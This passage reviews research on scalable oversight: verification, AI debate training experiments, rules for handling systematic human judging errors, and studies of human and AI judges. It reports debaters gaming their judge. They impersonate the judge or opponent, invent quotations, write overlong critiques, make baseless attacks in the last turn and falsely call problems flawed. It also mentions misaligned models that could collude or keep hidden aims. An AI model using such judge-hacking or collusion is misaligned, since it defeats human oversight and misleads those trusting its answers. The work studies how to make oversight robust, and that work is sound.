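Verification aims to prove mathematically that no input makes the model behave badly. One way to do this without checking each input is to show that every number inside the network always stays within a certain range, and that no combination of numbers within those ranges leads to a bad output. A model that passes this test is safe on every input, but a safe model may fail it, because the ranges allow many combinations that no real input could produce.

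These proofs are difficult for large networks. Christiano hoped that developers could train models to be easier to verify, especially if the model satisfies the property being proved by a wide margin. A more serious problem is that a proof needs a precise specification of bad behaviour, and nobody can write one for catastrophes in general.

An amplified overseer could replace the specification. Suppose developers have a model of the person H that they trust on small questions. A group built from copies of that model is then also trustworthy, though slow. Developers could verify that the fast model distilled from the group never does anything the group would classify as catastrophic. The fast model would then become the trusted starting point for the next round. Developers would still have to establish trust in the first model another way, perhaps by limiting it to a narrow range of questions.

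Shah thought verification would fail without a specification unless developers combined verification with other methods. Passing a guarantee from one model to the next seemed possible in theory but would take a lot of computation, because most verification techniques rely on checking the specification as often as needed, and here each check requires running a large group of models. The group's judgements would also have to extend to every possible input, including inputs unlike any it had encountered.

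Christiano replied that a slower specification should only make verification take somewhat more work. Shah expected a proof to need many times more consultations of the specification than training does, with the gap growing as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano wasn't sure this was true in general. He thought verification might add little work if training teaches a hard behaviour and the property to prove is easy enough that even an untrained model has it.

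## Whether an opponent protects the judge when both sides are trained to win

A safety case based on debate needs a judge that keeps favouring true answers while two models are trained to win its verdicts. Most debate experiments don't test this, because their debaters weren't trained against the judge. Suppose a judge tends to believe any criticism written in capital letters. An untrained critic seldom writes that way, so the weakness barely affects the results. But a critic rewarded for each win will probably discover the weakness eventually and then use capitals in every debate.

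Experiments with untrained debaters measure average-case reliability, or how well a judge copes with the arguments that models ordinarily write. Training debaters to win searches for arguments that the judge gets wrong. Debate could therefore help a judge in ordinary tests and still fail in training. It could also add little in ordinary tests but a lot in training, if the opponent mainly stops the other side's tricks from working.

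### What a critic does for an untrained judge

When an untrained critic helps, it does so mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and logic puzzles and then defended its answers. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right, with or without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic and rejected right ones about as often as without it.

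The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With a critic present, judges in these pairs did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In a pair built from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, that share fell from 82% to 31% when a critic joined. With only five pairs tested, the two conditions are little more than a plausible hypothesis.

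The judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, an essay on the same experiments, pointed out that macro-F1 can improve even if the judge is guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of them at random scores 0.40, and one that accepts 50% at random scores 0.50. But that change would also make the judge reject far more right answers, which didn't happen here. A second objection in the discussion is harder to answer. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so it had less reason to attack a right answer than Bob has in a debate where he wins only if Alice loses.

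People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements about subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with one AI that argued for a single answer didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

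Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no way of combining AI judges gave a significant gain, however many judges took part. In panels of copies of one model, correct judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than incorrect judges in the minority corrected theirs. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters, so a false statement could be more persuasive than a true one even when nobody had searched for the most persuasive wording.

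*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early training experiment that gave some grounds for optimism, because a judge's accuracy on questions about long reading passages rose as the debaters got better at winning. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, the speaker says that debate was the only method tested in which a stronger debater significantly improved the judge's accuracy. But the experimenters assigned each debater a side, and half the time that side was wrong, so the result doesn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

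### Gemini debaters before a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the clearest test of that question so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge was frozen during training, so it never learned to resist any trick that worked on it. In a comparison run, the same judge read Alice's solutions without Bob taking part. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results and to train another model for comparison.

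They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which shows how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

(right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(accepted × rejected × right × wrong)

Each term is a number of answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. Now suppose Alice learns to present wrong answers so well that the judge accepts 27 of them. Her average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.90, but the coefficient falls to 0 because the judge now accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, nine-tenths.

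Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily, and her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

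The accuracy lasted, which probably matters more than the extra two points. A developer without correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training then.

The transcripts show that, without an opponent, Alice learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or Bob. These appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone and declared that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In the debates, the judge kept working through Alice's solution step by step. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally said the problem was flawed, but she didn't develop the other tricks.

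Alice may have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses in debate partly because she trained more slowly. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. She therefore changed less with each step than in the runs without Bob. There were also only three runs with the judge alone and four with debate.

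Simpler remedies didn't work. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, Alice learned to exploit this arrangement faster than the original one. Making her write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made it decline faster afterwards. In early tests, adding a critic that didn't learn gave no better results than having no critic.

### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

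Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and a longer debate in which Alice also rebuts Bob's critique. The judge's verdicts were least reliable with Alice alone and most reliable with the rebuttal, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal made Alice almost as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Adding the rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge.

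The arguments themselves were poor. Bob bluffed the handicapped judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and made accusations of her own, but the judge turned back to the mathematics. Her first answers improved even though neither side learned to argue honestly about them.

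### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another test, Alice was instructed to give a wrong final answer. Her accuracy started much lower but climbed to about the same peak as before, because it was easier to earn reward by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. Early in training she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to answer wrongly. By the end she behaved indistinguishably from an Alice who had never received the instruction.

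Bob's instructions were to talk the judge into the wrong verdict. With the handicapped judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge still believed him. This made the judge's verdicts worse, although Alice improved about as much as she did against an ordinary Bob.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction at the top of a conversation, and an Alice who openly follows it receives low rewards until she stops. A model that had acquired a hidden aim earlier might keep it while answering correctly throughout training, and these experiments couldn't detect that.

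### How critics hack the judge

Training rewards Bob as much as Alice for exploiting the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his critiques, Bob learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. His critiques grew much longer, and he won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues. If Bob can win against any solution, Alice is rewarded no more for a right answer than for a wrong one, so her reward no longer trains her to do mathematics correctly.

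The solution was to cap each critique at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. Bob could still reason in private at any length. All three caps kept the training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues did not test caps above 150 words, so it isn't clear how much longer the critiques could be before accuracy collapses.

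A cap also restricts honest criticism. Bob can point out an arithmetic slip in 50 words, but he might need several pages to explain why the job-training paper's comparison group is misleading. Kenton and colleagues recognize this drawback and hope that better rules or stronger judges will make the cap unnecessary.

Instructions restrained Bob much less than the cap did. In one version, his prompt told him to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and he often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He ended up behaving the same way whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest evidence against Alice, because the reward was the same. Sometimes he pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, and sometimes he quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it allowed complex numbers.

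Kenton and colleagues accept some of this. Only Alice's first answer matters once the model is in use, so they compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws don't inspire confidence. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

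Part of the trouble may be that this judge is hard to convince of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or that it held too firmly to its first impression.

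Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which critics did more damage. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both Alice and Bob on an easier set of mathematics problems, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, debate improved Alice's answers more than training on the judge's verdict alone, but less than training on the correct answers. In the longer version of the debate, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers.

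This Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, where he spoke twice, he learned to say first that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in his final message, when Alice could no longer reply. The same pattern developed with a stronger judge, but more slowly. The experiments used a single random seed, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

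Alice can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse because she learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Most right answers lose, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training still favors right answers. Once Bob's attacks work equally well against right and wrong answers, the difference in reward disappears. This may have happened in the Gemini runs without a word limit.

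### More pressure without more training

Training runs are expensive, and it can be hard to tell which part of a debate is responsible for the result. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the combinations. The researchers could then ask what would happen if Alice drew n solutions at random from her pool of N, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the best score. The probability that she ends up with the solution ranked r from the bottom is

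(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of appearing in a single draw and an 18% chance of appearing in ten. A larger n therefore puts more pressure on the judge, and the researchers could vary the pressure from Alice and from Bob separately.

On programming problems without a critic, more selection by Alice made the judge view her answers more favourably, even as they became less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on grid puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs, where giving Alice extra time to think was more useful. Selecting Bob's strongest critiques made no measurable difference to Alice's accuracy, so an ordinary critic seemed enough.

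This appears to conflict with the early Gemini runs, in which a critic that didn't learn was no help, but selection can only choose among solutions a model already writes. If one solution in a million impersonates the judge, keeping the best of 20 will almost never find one, whereas training can make the trick more common until it appears everywhere. A fixed critic may be good enough until Alice develops tricks it can't answer. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main analysis, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better Bob.

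In a newer version of the 2018 image experiment, the judge had to classify a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. A player who could see the whole picture committed to a label and revealed squares to support it, either alone or in turn with an opponent. The experimenters tested a wider range of play than in 2018, from random picks to perfect play, which they calculated by searching every possible game.

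On all six sets of images, a lone player committed to the true label less often with perfect play than with random play, by 3 to 23 percentage points. When the player faced an equally skilled opponent, the change from random to perfect play ranged from a 4-point drop to a 2-point rise. Perfect play is the strongest possible in this game, so the opponent did protect the judge against the worst case.

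The protection added little information. Averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four squares, with no strategic player, worked nearly as well as debate. The judge in these tests had trained only on random squares. When the experimenters trained judges on strategically chosen squares, a lone player did about as well as a pair of debaters. The players could also reveal only real parts of the picture, while a debater who uses words can invent a quotation.

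### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate might restrain Bob better than a word limit, because he gives probabilities instead of arguments and so can't use capital letters. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models under such rules, but the models learned almost nothing.

Most of the experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as both Alice and Bob. Alice broke down claims about long reading passages, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim, and a much stronger model decided which subclaims were true. Over 100 rounds of training, Bob's estimates stayed around 60% accurate. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

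Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from this kind of training, and they argue that scale isn't the only problem. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed close to 50% even though he could read the passage. Models that play this badly can't show whether the rules reward honesty. The debates were also too shallow to contain the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to defeat, and Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory.

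### What could reconcile the results

The training experiments that did change the models' behaviour differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Judge | Last speaker | Limit on each critique | Alice's answers | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, early runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Bob | None | Accuracy collapsed | Bob won almost every debate |
| Kenton and colleagues, main runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Bob | 50 to 150 words | Improved and stayed near their peak | Stable for much longer than without Bob |
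| Kenton and colleagues, handicapped judge with rebuttal | The same model without reasoning | Alice | Word limit | Almost as good as in the main runs | Less accurate, with a similar rate of decline |
| Qwen debaters, longer version | Llama 3.1 8B | Bob | 768 tokens | Improved | Rejected more and more right answers |

Task difficulty is one likely reason for the different results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. If Alice is right 90% of the time, an honest Bob can win only one debate in ten, and nearly all the reward still available to him comes from false attacks. On harder problems, he more often has a real error to point out, so honest criticism earns him more reward.

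Critique length may also matter. A message of 768 tokens is roughly 500 to 600 words, about four times the highest cap in the Gemini experiments, so the Qwen critic had much more room for the rhetoric the cap was meant to prevent.

The last speaker has an advantage because nobody can answer a false statement in the final message. Kenton and colleagues also note that Bob can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she must write a solution that survives any critique. This could explain why rebuttals made no difference for Elasky and colleagues but helped the handicapped judge. Alice had little to rebut when critics were untrained, because they seldom made up objections and their most common mistake was approving a wrong answer. Trained critics, however, constantly made false claims.

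Giving Alice the last word can pass the advantage to her. On the formal proofs in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the rebuttal made the judge more favourable to her while her answers got worse. The experimenters who used the Qwen model suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time instead. They also considered a large penalty for Bob whenever Alice can show that a critique is spurious. Nobody appears to have tried either rule in training to see whether Bob finds a way around it.

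A judge that checks claims for itself gives Bob less to exploit. The ordinary Gemini judge worked through the mathematics, but the handicapped one could do little except decide whom to believe. The judges that didn't benefit from a critic in Elasky and colleagues' tests were in much the same position. Judges that reason can still be fooled, though. In a March 2026 experiment without an opponent, a model trained against such judges could learn to give misleading answers that fooled other AI judges too.

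### Stronger debaters than these

Kenton and colleagues' judge withstood the debaters that one training process produced, but a better search might still find debaters that defeat it. To track training, they matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from up to 5% earlier or later in the same run. After about 40% of the run, neither side was clearly improving. Both could have found good strategies, or this training method could just have stopped finding better ones. Since one model played both roles, learning to attack may also have interfered with learning to solve.

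Such stability can be misleading. Self-play left the Go program KataGo vulnerable to a separately trained adversary. A comparable test of debate would freeze the judge and the trained Bob, then train a new Alice only to get wrong answers accepted. A second test would train a new Bob to get right answers rejected. None of these experiments with language models included such an attack.

Alice might also learn to use a trick everywhere after finding that it works on a small number of questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

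The accuracy figures are averages, so they could hide a rare kind of problem on which Alice always fails. Mathematics also gives the judge something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge will find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no clear right answer.

All of this assumes that both debaters are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues say that debate gives an accurate signal only under that condition, and that models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Their method is meant to start with models that don't collude and keep them from learning to. A word limit or an extra rebuttal can't bring out an objection that Bob withholds.

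## What happens when the judge is wrong in unknown places

Every guarantee for debate depends on the answers people give at the end. Li and colleagues' rules, for example, give Bob a good chance of reaching one of Alice's false subclaims, but Alice is caught only if the person who judges the last subclaim says it is false.

Suppose the debate about the job-training paper ends with the question of whether the trainees and the comparison group were similar enough to compare. They weren't, because the trainees had volunteered for the course. If one judge says they were because he misread a table, the error is random, and asking a few more people will probably correct it. But if most people think any two groups with the same average age and schooling are similar enough, the error is systematic, and asking more people won't correct it.

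Alice can also steer the debate towards people's systematic errors. If people misjudge one in 20 kinds of closing question, and Alice has no influence over which kind comes up, they misjudge about 5% of debates. But Alice decides how to split her claim, so she can put the false part where people won't recognise it, and Bob may lose even if he traces the falsehood to the closing question.

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* traces people's systematic errors to causes such as limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) adds that judgments depend on context and that people can check only what their expertise covers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if they aren't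 trying to sabotage the research, because much of the work has no clear standard to judge it by and people judge it with consistent biases.

### Letting Bob overwrite answers

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, has proposed a rule that takes such errors into account. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts with a debate that would give safe results if people made no mistakes. He then assumes that they do make mistakes, but not too many:

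people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ

Here μ is the frequency with which each question comes up. Nobody knows which questions people get wrong. The debate then gets the following extra rule.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. Together they may make up at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. If the debate ends on a question that Bob has rejected, he decides the answer. Otherwise a person answers it.

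Bob can reject exactly the questions people get wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then ends as it would before a perfect judge, so Alice gains nothing from people's errors. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore wins only if her argument survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make.

Suppose there are 100 possible questions, all equally common, and ε is 3%, so Bob can overwrite three answers. Alice correctly says that the paper's wage data are reliable. Whether she wins depends on how she argues.

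| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must overwrite to defeat it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, all necessary | 1 | Bob |
| A majority of nine spot checks, of which six support her | 2 | Bob |
| A majority of nine spot checks, of which eight support her | 4 | Alice |

The last argument should win because, if people are wrong on at most three questions, at least five of the eight favourable answers are right, and five is a majority of nine.

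Now suppose the data are unreliable. Only three of the nine checks support them, but people wrongly approve three more. Alice would win six to three without the new rule, but under it Bob corrects the three mistakes and she loses.

The drawback is that Alice also loses with the first two arguments in the table, even though her claim is true. Li and colleagues' limit on fractional block sensitivity has a similar drawback, but Irving's rule counts questions instead of subclaims. If all nine spot checks depended on the same question about one survey, Bob would only have to overwrite that one answer.

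Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob's computing power is limited, he can reject only a set of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he might miss errors that have no recognisable pattern. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee would remain, but he isn't confident.

### A saved copy of Bob

Bob could list three questions out of 100, but a real debate has more possible final questions than he could write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the main question. Cliff serves as the rule for rejecting answers, so the developer asks Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer to a question.

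The developer restores Cliff to the same saved state before each question. Cliff can't remember earlier questions, so he can't reject a question on one branch of the argument and accept it on another. Alice and Bob both continue from that saved state, so they should be able to predict what he will reject.

The developer also has to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions, by drawing questions from μ and asking him about each. This requires no human judgments. A sample of 3,000 questions is enough to easily distinguish a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate, since Cliff would reject about 30 questions at 1% and about 60 at 2%.

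It is less clear how Cliff could do his job well. He has to know, before the debate begins, which of people's answers are wrong on any question that might come up. Irving would prefer to build up Cliff's knowledge as the debate moves down the tree of claims, but doesn't know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the developer can't just give each branch its own share of the rejections.

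### Ordinary questions and the questions in a debate

The assumption about ε means little unless we specify which questions it covers. It could cover the questions people ordinarily answer, or the ones debates end on once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that these can be extremely different.

Suppose people ordinarily face a million equally common questions and get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If two trained debaters send a judge 500 questions, all from those 10,000, the judge will get every one wrong even though the error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

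People's error rate in ordinary use limits their error rate in debates only if debates don't favour particular questions too strongly. If people are wrong on 1% of questions in ordinary use, and no question is more than ten times as common in debates, they are wrong on at most 10% of the questions in debates. If some questions are 100 times as common, people could be wrong on all the questions in debates.

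How many of these errors Bob can correct depends on how the developer counts his rejections. If he may reject 1% of ordinary questions, he can reject all 10,000 that people get wrong, and Alice gains nothing by steering towards them. But he can reject any other 10,000 instead. The job-training paper probably raises far fewer questions than that, so he could overwrite every answer about it, and Alice couldn't prove anything. Checking Cliff on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal anything unusual.

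If Bob may instead reject 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he can overwrite only five of the 500 wrong answers, and the other 495 remain.

The developer could try to avoid both problems by counting errors separately for each claim. Bob could then overwrite only 1% of the questions that bear on the job-training paper. But people would have to be right on 99% of the questions about every claim, including those where they are easiest to mislead. This is a much stronger assumption than a 1% error rate overall.

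A developer can at least find out which questions debates produce by running the trained debaters and recording where the debates end. The ordinary distribution may be harder to determine. In either case, as Irving says, it is still an assumption that people are right on all but a fraction ε of questions.

### Objections to the proposal

Wei Dai raised two objections in the discussion of Irving's proposal. One was that nobody can measure ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

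Irving replied that more effort sometimes produces more accurate answers. Suppose ordinary judges answer 1,000 questions drawn from μ, and teams of experts then spend a week on each. If the experts disagree with the judges on 12 questions and are right each time, the judges' error rate is at least about 1.2%. Irving acknowledged that this requires knowing μ, which is hard. This method also misses any errors that the experts share with the judges, which are the main worry here.

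Irving's other suggestion was for the developer to raise ε until Alice can no longer win enough true arguments to make progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He said that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the most protection that still allows useful work, but people's real error rate could still be higher than ε.

Dai also objected that many true claims might become impossible to prove. He offered an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. In it, the person is replaced by an oracle that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. If Alice can't prove the answer by herself, she has to rely on the oracle's answers about that program and related ones. These are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would help her.

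Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose his set after seeing the main question. He does in the version with Cliff, because the developer saves the copy at that point. Irving's reply covered how to set ε but did not address the analogy. The objection seems right whenever the questions about one claim make up less than ε of the total, as with the job-training paper. If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, he could not target one paper, but he would then have to foresee people's errors on every subject.

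Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought the proposal needed a more complex account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and manipulation tends to produce errors in a predictable direction. The model assigns each question a fixed distribution of answers, so if reading Alice's flattering summary changes a judge's answers, the question has to include everything the judge read beforehand. Each such question is then extremely rare, and measurements on ordinary questions are an even poorer guide to how the judge will answer it.

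### Proofs that allow for some wrong answers

Two papers from 2026, one by Chen and colleagues, avoid part of this difficulty by counting errors within a single calculation. Both use one prover and no opponent, and both require the calculation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of people's answers change. Suppose checking the job-training paper involves asking people 10,000 questions, and ε is 5%. The verdict on the paper must then stay the same if any 500 answers change. Since one answer can affect which questions come later, Chen and colleagues define robustness by recalculating the later questions after each change and counting only the answers altered directly.

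The prover can't steer the questions towards people's weak points, because the calculation and the paper determine what is asked. Whoever writes the paper still has some influence over the questions.

Checking takes little human effort. The prover supplies an answer to each of the 10,000 questions and proves that these answers lead to its verdict. If the verdict is wrong, more than 500 of the answers must differ from what people would say. The checker picks 90 of the questions at random and asks people to answer them, which exposes a wrong verdict with at least 99% probability.

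This catches a prover that misreports people's answers. Robustness also offers some protection against people's own mistakes, since up to 500 mistakes can't change the verdict. But Chen and colleagues assume that the calculation is robust, whereas Irving's Bob tests each argument by trying to overturn it. If 800 of the 10,000 questions are about volunteers and people misjudge all 800, the proof can succeed and the verdict can still be wrong.

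A prover could also cheat by making up answers as the checker asks for them. One of Chen and colleagues' methods uses cryptography to commit the prover to its answers in advance. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cryptography by using the same trick that keeps Cliff consistent. The checker asks for one answer, restores the prover to its state just after it worked out all the answers, and asks for another, so no answer can depend on what else the checker asked. The method works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

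Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image classifier in place of the human judge. Evaluating their largest calculation directly would have taken about 67 million queries to the classifier, but the checker typically needed about 76, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. With simple random sampling, 76 queries can achieve this only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, and few arguments about a real paper would be that robust. The test also treated the classifier's answers as correct, so it measured how few queries a checker needs to catch a lying prover, but not how well the method works when the judge is wrong.

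### How people go wrong as judges

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people judging an AI's answers in fields they didn't know. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants read an answer written by GPT-4 and then researched it online. Half of them also got research questions from the same model, meant to help them test its claims.

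This help had no overall benefit. More time and better access to sources would normally reduce random errors, but in both groups, doing their own research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, participants talked to the model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. Others also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate. They scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

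Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people with an AI assistant had done better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the assistant, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations. But if participants did rely on the model in this way, the method would stop providing real oversight once the model knew more than the person about everything.

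These experiments didn't test full debates, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Recchia also co-wrote a paper on debate itself, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026).

An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), reached a more favourable conclusion about debate, but its judges began with no strong opinion on the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited judges who already accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Among those who accepted it, 8.6% of judgments went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after advice from a single AI. Among the doubters, the two methods produced similar changes. Debate therefore protected judges who already accepted the consensus,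 but did much less to correct those who doubted it.

The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments corrected some of their false beliefs, but after a debate they were still wrong about 42% of the time. They judged whole disputes about unfamiliar technology, not the simple questions that are supposed to come at the end of a debate, so this figure isn't an estimate of ε. But it shows how much a debate has to simplify a dispute before an assumed error rate of 1% becomes believable.

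Judges' stated confidence partly predicted whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments that people made after reading a debate, 61.3% were correct. Among the 27.6% of judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. A developer could use only these confident judgments for training, but a quarter of them would still be wrong, and debaters could learn to make judges confident.

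Accuracy didn't improve either when small groups of judges discussed the debate afterward for up to ten minutes; it went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

False beliefs were even harder to correct in AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold a false belief about the general subject, chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The model may partly have been following its instructions, which told it to judge from the assigned point of view unless it found strong reasons to change its mind.

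Carro and colleagues note that their results measure average-case reliability, because the experimenters assigned the statements that the debaters argued for. They cite a theoretical paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that the crucial test is how judges handle the claims an adversary can present to them. A debater that could choose its own claims would look for those on which people most often side with the false statement.
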